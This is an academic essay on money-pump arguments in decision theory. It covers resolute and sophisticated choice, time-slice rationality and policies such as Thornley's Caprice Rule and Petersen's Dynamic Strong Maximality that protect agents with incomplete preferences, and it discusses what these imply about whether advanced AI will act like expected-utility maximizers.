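In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works on people who look ahead, which he describes in *Money Pump with Foresight*. There are still three rounds, but the dean now repeats any offer she refuses. Working backwards, she sees that she will accept whatever he offers in the last round and in the second round too. If she refuses in the first round, she will make two trades and become an associate professor at a cost of $40. If she accepts, she will make three trades and become a full professor at a cost of $60. She prefers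 the full professorship even at the higher price, so she accepts all three offers.

This pump's weak point is that she has to predict what she would do after making a mistake. If refusing the first offer is irrational, then refusing it would give her some reason to doubt that she will choose rationally afterward. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by reversing the order of the offers and ending the process as soon as she accepts one.

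1. The dean offers to leave her alone, as a full professor, for $20.
2. If she refuses, he offers to make her an associate professor for free.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to make her an assistant professor for free.

If she refuses all three, she keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. But she would accept the third offer, because she prefers assistant to full professor. Refusing the second offer would therefore make her an assistant professor. She would rather be an associate professor, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore make her an associate professor. She would rather pay $20 to be a full professor, so she accepts the first offer and pays the dean for the job she already has.

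This reasoning assumes only that she stays rational, and expects to, as long as she has made no mistakes. Suppose it were rational to refuse both of the first two offers. She would then still be rational at the third and would accept it, so refusing the second was a mistake. If refusing the first offer is rational, then, she must accept the second. But accepting the second leaves her as an associate professor, which she likes less than paying the $20, so refusing the first offer is also irrational.

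The dean can make her lose any amount, provided she would always pay one more cent to move to the job she prefers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a long series of offers in which the last costs one cent, the one before it two cents, and so on back to the first, which costs $1,000,000.02. The same backward reasoning leads her to accept the first offer.

### Where the argument uses separability

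The reasoning starts from the prediction that she would accept the third offer. At that point she can only be an assistant professor or a full professor, and she prefers to be an assistant professor. The prediction relies on separability, the assumption that only the options she can still reach matter.

It might otherwise have mattered that she has turned down the associate professorship, which she likes better than being an assistant professor, or that she may have refused the first two offers so that she could keep the full professorship for free. If either fact could make it rational for her to refuse the third offer, she could count on keeping her job for free and would have no reason to pay the $20.

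To compare ways of choosing, we need to know which plans are worth adopting when preferences go in a circle. Suppose an academic thinks each of three jobs is worse than one of the others. Gustafsson considers a rule that rejects an option only if some other option beats it and also beats everything the rejected option beats. This rule allows all three jobs but rejects paying for the full professorship when she could have kept it for free.

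| Way of choosing | Original offers, $20 for each trade | Reversed offers |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic: treats each offer as the only one | Full professor, $60 poorer | Assistant professor, for free |
| Naive: picks a good plan, but reconsiders at every step | Possibly full professor, $60 poorer | Associate or assistant professor, for free |
| Sophisticated: predicts her own later choices | Assistant professor, for $20 | Full professor, $20 poorer |
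| Resolute: picks a good plan and carries it out | Full professor for free, assistant for $20 or associate for $40, as planned | Any of the three jobs for free, as planned |

With the original offers, a naive candidate might plan to become an associate professor and accept the first two trades. When the third offer comes, she reconsiders and pays to become a full professor again. With the reversed offers, only the sophisticated candidate pays for the job she already has. A myopic one sees no point in doing so, and ends up with a job she likes better. The resolute candidate is the only one who never pays for the job she started with. If she plans to remain a full professor, she has to turn down the assistant professorship at the end, although she prefers it.

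The philosopher Arif Ahmed has suggested a less demanding defence, which he calls self-regulation. The candidate avoids any option that might lead to an outcome she would have rejected if she were choosing among all the plans, where she can. With the reversed offers, this rules out paying the $20, so she becomes an associate professor instead.

Gustafsson replies with a different pump. Suppose the candidate will draw one of the three jobs at random, with equal chances. Before the draw, the dean offers to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he will offer after the draw to exchange her job for the one she prefers to it, for $40. She would accept this exchange whichever job she drew, so refusing the first offer would give her the same equal chances of the three jobs at a cost of $40 instead of $20. She can't rely on herself to take the draw for free, so self-regulation doesn't stop her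 from paying the $20. A resolute candidate refuses both offers and pays nothing.

### The case for sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He argues on practical grounds that the sophisticated candidate pays $20 for something she could have had for free by making a plan and carrying it out. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes his description of a "cooperative arrangement" between an agent's present self and its future selves. On this view, a good plan can justify a step that the agent would not take if it considered that step alone.

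Gustafsson objects that there is no satisfactory account of how the candidate sticks to her plan. She might act against her preference when the third offer arrives. But her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about, so if she prefers the assistant professorship, it would be irrational to refuse it. The philosopher David Gauthier has defended this kind of resolve on the grounds that carrying out the plan still leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this comparison is out of date by the third offer, because paying the $20 is no longer an option and the alternative to her plan is a job she prefers.

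Another possibility is that adopting the plan changes her preferences. According to Rabinowicz, this is how McClennen explains why a resolute agent isn't tempted to deviate. Gustafsson replies that someone who has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation has done what the argument says she should. If adopting the plan instead makes her unable to accept the later offers, she is like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. The original problem did not include the option of binding herself, and we could attach a large enough penalty to it that she would not take it.

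She might also care about sticking to her plans, or about not being exploited. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about either for its own sake. He cites John Broome's 1992 review of McClennen's book for the point that having decided on a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it now. Her original reasons for the plan may or may not still apply. A free option that she can no longer have is a sunk cost, and people generally think we should ignore sunk costs.

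This part of the argument requires a view about what it is rational to care about. Schwarz points out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* that a money pump works only if the same outcome appears at several places in a decision tree. That may be impossible if an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, because the agent might care about which choices it made along the way. Gustafsson avoids this problem by restricting which differences between outcomes a rational agent can care about, and he acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory of rationality.

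### The resolute chooser's replies

Rabinowicz rejects the claim that adopting a plan is an extra option. A resolute agent "is not a robot", he writes, and still has to decide at every step. The candidate can accept the third offer but decides not to, so she still faces the original problem. But he thinks resoluteness is a useful ability, not a requirement of rationality. People have it to different degrees and can improve it with practice. Someone who lacks it can still decide rationally at each moment, given what she expects to do later.

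A resolute candidate can also answer the objection that her reason for the plan is out of date. She reached the third offer without paying only because she could rely on herself to refuse it. If she were someone who would accept it, she would have known this at the start and paid the $20. Her opponent can reply that this explains why it is good to be someone who would refuse, but not why she should refuse now that the $20 is safe. They disagree about whether the benefits of having a disposition can justify the acts it leads to.

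In 2020, Johanna Thoma made the more general objection that backward induction and the ban on avoidable losses depend on different standards of success. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should always aim for the best of what it can still get. Criticizing the $20 payment makes sense if the agent should do well by its preferences over the outcomes available at the start. Neither standard supports both parts of the argument. Thoma directs this objection at a stronger ban than Gustafsson's, but he still responds to it. He says that we can accept both standards because they never conflict for an agent that satisfies expected utility theory. If an agent's preferences make it impossible to meet both, he concludes, something is wrong with those preferences.

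This response works only if both standards are requirements of rationality. A resolute chooser accepts the standard based on the initial options but denies that she must also choose as if each decision were a fresh start. Gustafsson can fairly say that the two standards are compatible in expected utility theory, but this does not show that an agent must satisfy both.

### Requirements that apply only at a time

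Some philosophers reject resolute choice because they think all requirements of rationality apply to an agent at a particular time. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss are the best-known defenders of this view. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that the attitudes an agent ought to have at a time do not directly depend on its attitudes at other times. The past can matter only through its effect on the agent's present state of mind, for example by leaving a memory.

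Hedden argues that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. He also uses puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates one exact copy of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we can work out what the copy in Los Angeles ought to believe from her evidence alone, without knowing who she is. The example is about belief, but a similar argument about action would count against resolute choice, because a plan the candidate made yesterday would have no more authority over her than a plan somebody else made.

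This view also undermines money-pump arguments. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent's only options are the decisions it can make now, so a sequence of actions is neither rational nor irrational. Acting to its own disadvantage over time therefore does not show that an agent's preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz reaches a similar conclusion by comparing an agent at different times to a married couple. Suppose neither spouse has cyclic preferences, but they disagree and either can trade their shared possessions. A trader can sell a swap to the wife, then the husband, then the wife again, so that the couple pays three times to get back what it started with, even though neither spouse has acted irrationally.

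Hedden also compares exploitation over time with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Gustafsson replies that the players in this game want different things, whereas the candidate has the same preferences throughout. Her later self also knows what her earlier self has done, so he thinks the two should have no trouble coordinating. But she compares four possible outcomes at the start and only two by the third offer, when the preferences she has had all along favour the assistant professorship. If separability is correct, this is enough to stop her from coordinating, though Gustafsson would then blame her cyclic preferences.

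If Hedden is right, we need to explain why paying for what one could have kept seems so foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem…*, describes someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. Neither trade obviously violates a requirement that applies at the time. Doody suggests that people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves, and that a pointless reversal makes this harder.

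To test this idea, Doody compares two game shows. In one, a contestant puts a $50 voucher in a box containing a beach holiday, then changes her mind and takes a box with only a skiing holiday. In the other, the contestant knows which holiday she prefers but has to guess which box contains it, and she puts the voucher in the wrong one. Both contestants miss out on $50, but only the first seems irrational. Doody thinks this is because the first could have hidden her mistake by taking the beach holiday, while the second could not have hidden hers. He adds that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about creatures with no social life or agents that care only about money. If he is right, the intuition behind Gustafsson's ban on avoidable losses may reflect human social life more than rationality.

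*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement, to fill in the details of one's partial plans, does not apply at a single time. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden allows that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements that apply at a time. Neither proposal would require the candidate to refuse the third offer, since filling in a plan is different from sticking to it when one would prefer something else.

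Gustafsson's argument therefore needs a position between Hedden's and McClennen's. If Hedden is right that we can never criticize an agent for what it does over time, the $20 payment is not a fault. If McClennen is right that an agent's earlier plans can justify its later choices, the agent doesn't have to make the payment.

### Whether the policy view proves too much

A natural worry about resolute choice is that it would excuse almost any preferences. If avoiding money pumps were the only test, even cyclic preferences would pass, because an agent with them can avoid every money pump by following a policy of never completing one. Thornley's rule for incomplete preferences also protects the candidate. It forbids an agent to choose anything it likes less than an option it has turned down. Once she has turned down the associate professorship, she can't become an assistant professor, so she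 keeps the full professorship for free.

But cyclic preferences also raise a simpler problem. Suppose the dean offers the candidate all three jobs at once. Whichever she chooses, she could have had one that she prefers, and Thornley's rule forbids all three. She makes only one choice, so the problem doesn't depend on separability, and planning doesn't help. Gustafsson mentions this as a separate argument against cyclic preferences and traces it to a 1964 paper by Gordon Tullock.

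Even this argument is not decisive. Rabinowicz treats a preference as a judgement about what to choose from a pair, and such judgements may not settle what to choose from three options. He calls a cycle benign if the agent can make a justified choice among all the options in it, and vicious if it can't. For example, someone who compares options by counting the respects in which each is better can end up with a cycle, and might reasonably consider all the options in it equally worth choosing. A resolute agent with a benign cycle picks an option worth choosing and sticks to it, but being resolute doesn't help with a vicious cycle because no plan is worth adopting. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that every set of options contains at least one worth choosing.

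The policy view therefore requires an agent to have some way of choosing among whole plans. If the agent chooses by looking for a plan to which it prefers no other, its preferences between plans can't all go in a circle. This supports only part of the transitivity axiom. It doesn't support completeness, because an agent with preferential gaps but no cycles can always find such a plan in a finite set. It also doesn't support independence, because an agent can violate that axiom and still have a favourite plan.

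A policy of never completing a pump can also leave the candidate worse off. Refusing all trades would protect her, but she would miss trades she wants, such as a single free offer to become an assistant professor. Refusing only the final step can be worse than being exploited. Suppose the dean makes the original three offers without warning, and she recognizes the pump only after accepting two of them. If she refuses the third, she remains an associate professor and has paid $40, which she considers worse than being a full professor who has paid $60. Her policy helps her only if she knows which offers are coming early enough to choose a good plan.

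Finding the best plan can also take more calculation when separability fails. An agent that might make any of 20 observations, with two possible actions after each, has about a million possible policies. If separability holds, it can find the best one with 20 separate comparisons. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* notes that if separability doesn't hold, working backwards in this way is at best an auxiliary tool.

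Critics have also objected that money-pump arguments prove too much. In one example, an agent receives an endless series of offers, each worth another dollar. It can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it accepts every offer, it has to give everything back and pay an extra dollar. Accepting each offer seems reasonable for anyone who prefers more money to less, yet accepting all of them leads to a loss. Gustafsson replies that an agent that looks ahead can't be rationally required to accept them all, because if it expected to accept every later offer, it would refuse the first.

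However, he accepts that the agent must miss out on some money, because wherever it stops, it could have had another dollar by continuing. He therefore counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, not every failure to obtain a sure benefit. The coherence argument needs a similar restriction. Every policy in this example is dominated, even for an agent that maximizes expected utility, so the claim that advanced AI will avoid dominated policies can apply only where an undominated policy exists.

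### A requirement on rational agents or a prediction about AI

Whether rationality requires separability does not settle whether advanced AI will satisfy it. Bales expects AI to avoid exploitation because developers want competent systems, but AI could avoid it in more than one way. Developers who found a system making pointless payments could stop them by giving it acyclic preferences or by making it carry out its plans, but only the first fix would bring the system closer to expected utility theory.

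An agent that ignores passed-up options can work backwards from the end of a problem and does not need to remember how it reached its current position. The stored values in Wentworth's examples work this way. Developers who want to save computation and memory therefore have a reason to build agents that satisfy separability. However, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* identifies psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with resolute choice, and this may be less of an obstacle for a machine, because a developer might be able to train it to carry out its plans more reliably than people do.

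Separability also fails for some agents by design. The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the principle because updateless agents, which give weight to possibilities that their observations have ruled out, can succeed in some decision problems only by violating it.

Rabinowicz proposes a way of choosing that applies whether or not an agent is good at following plans. The agent considers only the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them, and picks the best one. An agent with reliable control over its later choices will behave like a resolute chooser, while one without it may have to behave like a sophisticated chooser. An AI system could resemble either, depending on how its earlier plans affect its later choices. For example, a system that keeps no record of the offers it has refused cannot take them into account when it next chooses.

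## Incomplete preferences and the policies that protect them

To escape the dean's money pump, the job candidate had to turn down a job she preferred. An agent that lacks a preference between some of its options may be able to escape without giving up anything it prefers, so incomplete preferences are the best case for the policy view. Completeness also matters for the other axioms because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete.

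### Gaps and indifference

An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it has no preference between them and still has none after one is slightly improved. Thornley's example is someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, who may still have no preference if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

Gustafsson treats this insensitivity to small changes as part of the definition of a gap. If every gap closed at the slightest change, an agent with gaps would be no easier to exploit than an indifferent one, and completeness would have no practical content. He also assumes that gaps are symmetrical, so if the gap remains when a dollar is taken away from the egg, it also remains when the value of the album is reduced by some small amount.

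The test can mislead if indifference is not transitive. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. This person has no preference between a cup with one lump and a cup with two, and still has none if we improve the first cup to three lumps. The test therefore indicates a gap in their preferences, even though they can't taste the difference in either comparison. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions of rationality under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness.

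### Chang's money pump

Suppose a woman owns the egg and a dealer has the album. She has a preferential gap between the two, meaning that she prefers neither, and would still prefer neither if choosing one of them meant losing a dollar. The dealer makes her two offers, and she knows in advance what both will be.

1. He offers her the album for the egg.
2. If she accepts, he offers her the egg back for the album and a dollar.

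If she accepts both offers, she has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. The example has the structure of a money pump that Thornley and Gustafsson both trace to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who published it in 1997.

This money pump is non-forcing because the owner can keep the egg at the first offer, or the album at the second, without going against her preferences. Gustafsson considers the pump a poor way to exploit anyone, because the dealer might end up with an egg in place of his album.

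To build a forcing version, Gustafsson first argues that accepting the first offer is a mistake. If the owner accepts both offers, her series of choices is irrational, and he holds that such a series must include at least one irrational choice unless the preferences behind it are irrational. If separability holds, the second swap can't be the mistake, because by then she can only have the album or the egg with a dollar less, and she has no preference between them, so the mistake must be the first swap. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does afterwards, so the first swap is a mistake even if she stops there.

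This gives him a principle of precaution. The owner should not give up the egg for a later choice that might leave her with something worse and can't leave her with anything she likes better. The principle protects her from Chang's pump, but the dealer can exploit it with a longer series of offers.

1. He offers to leave her alone with the egg for $1.
2. If she refuses, he offers to leave her alone with the egg for $2.
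3. If she refuses again, he offers her the album for the egg.
4. If she refuses a third time, he offers her the album for the egg and $1.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. But she has a gap between the egg and the album with a dollar less, so she might accept the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her paying for an album she could have had for free, and it can't leave her with anything she prefers to the album. Precaution therefore requires her to accept the third offer. This means that the second offer is effectively a choice between paying $2 to keep the egg and having the album, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could then cost her $2, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to keeping the egg for $1, so she accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep the egg.

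Gustafsson uses separability both to show that the mistake in Chang's pump is the first swap and to predict that the owner might accept the second or fourth offer. An obvious reply is that she could refuse to pay when the time comes, instead of paying now to avoid the temptation. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain she will follow a tie-breaking rule in favour of the harmless option, and answers that his argument assumes nothing about what she expects to do. The rule would help her only if breaking it were irrational, which separability rules out. In a later paper, *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

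### Thornley's policy

Thornley's policy is never to choose anything worse than an option the agent has turned down. It protects the owner from both money pumps. In Chang's pump, an owner who has given up the egg won't accept the egg with a dollar less, so she keeps the album. In the longer series, she won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and she won't pay for the album after refusing it for free. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the egg or the album at no cost, so she has no reason to pay the dealer.

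Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs was stronger against the job candidate, who had to give up something she wanted. When the egg's owner keeps the album, she passes up nothing she now prefers to it. Gustafsson agrees that she can rationally keep it and denies only that rationality requires her to. An AI that reliably followed the policy would avoid the loss either way.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference. Suppose the agent can take A now, or give it up for a later choice between B and C.

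1. If the agent gives up A, at least one of B and C is not worse than A. Otherwise the agent would have foreseen that it would end up with something worse, and would have taken A.
2. Suppose the policy nevertheless requires the agent to act against a preference. Then the policy must exclude one option, say B, because it is worse than A, and leave only C, although the agent prefers B to C.
3. The agent then prefers A to B and B to C. If its strict preferences are transitive, it also prefers A to C.
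4. So B and C are both worse than A, which contradicts the first step.

The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices. If its preferences were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the policy would make it choose C when it preferred B. If it didn't know the offers, it might give up A and find only options worse than A left, all of which the policy forbids. Thornley argues that such a case is due to the agent's lack of knowledge, or to its reasoning if it fails to look ahead, and not to its preferences.

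An agent can avoid losses and still miss gains. Suppose the dealer improves the second offer, so that an owner who swaps the egg for the album can then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. If she keeps the egg at the start, she misses a free dollar. Wentworth had earlier proposed trading only for something strictly better than what one has. An owner following that rule would keep the egg, because she doesn't prefer the album to it. Thornley therefore proposed the Caprice Rule, which he named after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. An agent following it considers both past and future options, and will not settle for something worse than what it knows it could get. Under this rule, the owner makes the first swap and ends up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar.

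### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this idea into a general rule and proves what the rule achieves. Petersen starts from a rule for single choices that the philosopher Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent following Bradley's rule first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another. It then eliminates any option that it considers exactly as good as one already eliminated, and repeats this step until there are no more to eliminate. It may choose any remaining option.

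Bradley illustrates why the second step matters with a teacher who ranks three students from their ranges of scores.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is better at maths and level with him in English. Bob and Carol rank equally, because each is better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. When picking one of the three for a prize, the teacher rules out Bob because Ann is better, and rules out Carol because she is only as good as Bob. If only Ann and Carol are eligible, the teacher may pick either.

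This ranking isn't transitive, but Bradley thinks it is reasonable for someone who can't compare all the options. He requires only that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference. Bradley's rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences meet this condition, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this procedure to plans. Whenever the agent has a choice, it does the following.

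1. It lists the plans it can still carry out from its current position.
2. It eliminates plans by Bradley's procedure.
3. If several plans are left, it discards any that was worse than another plan at an earlier stage.
4. It picks any of the remaining plans.

In Chang's pump, the owner can plan to end up with the egg, the album, or the egg and a dollar less. She eliminates the last plan because it is worse than the first. If she plans to take the album and makes the first swap, she can then have only the album or the egg and a dollar less. Both options survive the second step because she prefers neither to the other, but the third step rules out the second swap, since that plan was worse than keeping the egg. The third step only chooses among options that survive the second, so it never makes her choose something she likes less than an available alternative.

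Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if non-forcing ones don't work either. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. Even a shortsighted agent that uses Bradley's rule is unexploitable when nothing is uncertain, provided it satisfies Suzumura's condition. Gustafsson's four offers are not a forcing money pump for this agent, because it does not follow his principle of precaution. The agent isn't opportunistic, however, because it could lose a dollar in Chang's pump.

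Dynamic Strong Maximality makes the agent opportunistic. The proof covers a naive chooser, which picks a good plan but reconsiders at every step. When nothing is uncertain, any plan this agent finds acceptable now will stay acceptable as the agent carries it out, and any plan it finds acceptable later was already acceptable at the start, so reconsidering does no harm. The result also holds under uncertainty if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The exceptions are unusual problems, such as those in which someone predicts the agent's later choice and uses that prediction to decide what to offer.

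A sophisticated chooser, which works backwards from its predicted later choices, doesn't need this restriction, but it can't predict its choice between two options if it prefers neither. Petersen adopts Rabinowicz's solution, in which the agent solves the whole problem once for each way it might choose between them, then picks the solution it likes best. Such an agent can still miss a sure gain if it uses only Bradley's rule. Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents this, whether or not there is uncertainty. Petersen considers a formal proof unnecessary for a resolute chooser, because an agent that picks a good plan and carries it out never ends up following a plan that was worse from the start.

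These results refute the claim that an agent with preferential gaps must sometimes follow a dominated policy, but they don't refute Gustafsson's argument, because the third step of the rule violates separability.

### When a gamble is better

Uncertainty makes it less obvious which policies are dominated. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the dealer will follow the first swap with an offer of the egg and an extra dollar. If the owner keeps the egg, half the time she misses out on a dollar, and half the time she misses out only on the album, which she doesn't prefer to the egg. One critic of Thornley argued that keeping the egg is dominated because it is sometimes worse than making the first swap and never better.

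This standard is too strict. Francis and Gustafsson show that it leads to a cycle, using an example structured like these three gambles on the draw of a card.

| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Egg and $1 | Album | Egg |
| Second gamble | Egg | Egg and $1 | Album |
| Third gamble | Album | Egg | Egg and $1 |

The first gamble is better than the second on card 1, and she has no preference between them on the other two cards. Likewise, the second is better than the third on card 2, and the third is better than the first on card 3. By the critic's standard, she should prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, although all three offer the same outcomes with the same chances.

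Francis and Gustafsson defend a standard on which only the chances of getting each prize matter. Suppose a coin toss gives the owner the egg on heads and the album on tails. A second gamble gives her the album and a dollar on heads and the egg and a dollar on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she doesn't prefer what the second gamble gives her. But it gives her the same chance of each prize, plus a dollar, so they argue that she should prefer it. Petersen's method gives the same result. It represents an agent with gaps in its preferences by a set of utility functions, and counts one gamble as better than another if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. On either approach, keeping the egg when the second offer is uncertain is not dominated, because it is the better choice on some ways of valuing the egg and the album.

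### Committees that make contracts

Even if a policy protects an agent with gaps in its preferences, the agent might gain by filling them. Wentworth's views on this changed between two posts. In *Why Subagents?*, from 2019, he argued that a system can avoid exploitation without maximizing any utility function. His main example was a financial market of traders who each maximize their own utility. Such a market can behave like a committee whose members all have a veto. It accepts a change only if every member wants it, so what it ends up with depends on where it starts. Wentworth concluded that any system that has incomplete preferences and can't be exploited can be described as a committee of this kind.

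The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts between the members. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell imagine that they must share a pizza and have the following utilities.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David Lorell | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least and Lorell likes it most. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza, and someone offers to swap it for anchovy and then to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. These offers have the same structure as the dealer's offer of the egg and an extra dollar. Wentworth vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom. If he gave up his veto on the first swap and Lorell gave up his on the second, they would get the pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

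A simple exchange of vetoes doesn't always benefit both Wentworth and Lorell. Suppose they start with mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80% of the time, and then receive one offer. If they have mushroom, they can swap it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, they can swap it for pepperoni. With their vetoes, Wentworth has an average utility of 1.2 and Lorell 2.6. If both gave up their vetoes, they would get anchovy 20% of the time and pepperoni 80% of the time. Wentworth's average would rise to 2.6, but Lorell's would fall to 2.2.

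Their solution is to randomize the contract. In this example, Wentworth always gives up his veto, and Lorell gives up his with probability 1/4. They then have pepperoni 20% of the time and anchovy 80% of the time. The share of anchovy is the same as before, and pepperoni replaces all the mushroom. Wentworth's average rises to 1.4 and Lorell's to 2.8.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever a system prefers A to B but has no preference between C and either of them. If a system has no three options related in this way, a utility function can describe it, because any remaining gaps in its preferences behave like indifference. They conclude that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves to more complete ones, and that only a system that maximizes utility has no reason to change further.

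Wentworth and Lorell point out several weaknesses in their own argument. The committee members must agree about which offers are likely, and they ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they write the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination could still be realistic if a designer or a training process chose the preferences of a shortsighted agent.

### Thornley's reply

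Thornley replied that the gain from the contract depends on the veto rule. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows that pepperoni will be available after anchovy makes the first swap even without a contract. It never ends up with mushroom, so it gains nothing from a contract that would replace mushroom with pepperoni. If the agent doesn't know about the later offer, it may miss the pepperoni, but it won't know that it did, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

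In Thornley's view, the remaining argument is about farsighted designers of shortsighted agents, and even then filling a gap may not help. Suppose an agent with a gap between A and B chooses A with probability p. In half of the situations it faces, choosing B would lead to an improved version of A, so the agent misses an improvement if it chooses A. In the other half, choosing A would lead to an improved version of B, so it misses an improvement if it chooses B. Its chance of missing an improvement is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always 0.5. Making the agent prefer A or B changes p but not this chance. If the first situation arises 60% of the time instead, making the agent always choose B reduces the chance of a miss to 40%. Making it farsighted would eliminate the misses without filling any gaps.

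Wentworth answered that looking ahead is not enough, because an agent in the real world rarely knows which trades it will be able to make. He suspected that the Caprice Rule relies on the simplicity of small decision trees. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery, comparing keeping A with a lottery between B and an improved A, and picking whichever it prefers, if it has a preference. The rule can therefore handle uncertainty, but this doesn't show that keeping gaps in preferences is as simple or efficient as filling them.

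Thornley also conceded that an agent with gaps may have no reason to keep them. An agent that prefers X to Y would normally resist having that preference reversed, because it would then choose what it now considers worse. But if an agent has a gap between X and Y, acquiring a preference for X would only lead it to choose X, which it doesn't consider worse than Y. So the agent might not resist a change that filled the gap, even if no money pump forced the change.

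### Whether following a plan fills the gaps

When an agent's policy refers to its past choices, each option it turns down restricts what it may choose later. After enough choices, the policy alone might make the agent behave exactly as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this process trammelling.

Suppose first that the agent knows the whole decision tree. Petersen relies on Bradley's distinction between the options an agent may choose, those it must choose, and the one it actually chooses. Imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and sets off towards the hay. We can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay. In the same way, an agent that picks one of several acceptable plans and carries it out has not lost any options that were acceptable at the start.

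This argument doesn't cover an agent that learns of further choices only after it has acted. Petersen proves that there is no trammelling if those choices bring no new outcomes, but new outcomes can cause some. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album, expecting no further offers, and the dealer then offers to swap back for a dollar. Although she has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, the extended version of Petersen's rule makes her keep the album, because she knew she could have kept the egg without paying.

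Petersen shows that such restrictions have a limit. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, the best option in each class always stays open. A collector of eggs, albums and vases who can never compare one kind of object with another remains free to choose among the best egg, the best album and the best vase, however many choices she has already made.

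The proof makes the demanding assumption that the options divide into classes such that no improvement, however large, would make the agent prefer an option in one class to one in another. Most people with a preferential gap between an egg and an album would take the album if it came with a million dollars. Their options don't divide in this way, so the bound doesn't apply to them. Petersen also leaves out cases that combine chance events with unexpected choices.

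In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the mule argument only moves the trammelling to the start. The agent somehow picks a plan at the first moment, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. In Wentworth's view, not knowing in advance which preferences the agent will adopt doesn't mean it adopts none. Petersen replied that the set of acceptable plans has not shrunk. An agent that picks an album over an egg and a dollar today could pick the egg and the dollar if it faced the same choice again, which an agent with a settled preference for the album would not do.

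### What an observer could infer

Wentworth and Petersen are both right about the behaviour they describe. Some utility function will fit whatever outcome an agent reaches in a single decision tree. Suppose we see an agent swap an egg for an album, swap back, and then refuse to trade the egg for the album and a dollar. The two swaps suggest that it prefers neither, and the refusal suggests that it isn't indifferent. But the agent might have liked the egg best all along and taken a roundabout route to it.

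Repeated choices from different sets of options reveal more. Petersen describes an agent that can choose from A, an improved A, and B. If it never picks A but sometimes picks each of the others, we could describe it as indifferent between B and the improved A. We then offer it B, an improved B, and the improved A. An indifferent agent would always take the improved B. If this agent sometimes takes the improved A, no single complete ranking fits its choices from both sets.

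Another possible explanation is that the agent draws a new complete ranking at random at the start of each problem and follows it until the end. This would produce the same range of choices as a preferential gap. So an agent that follows Petersen's rule can look like a utility maximizer within any one problem, even if no single utility function describes it across all problems.

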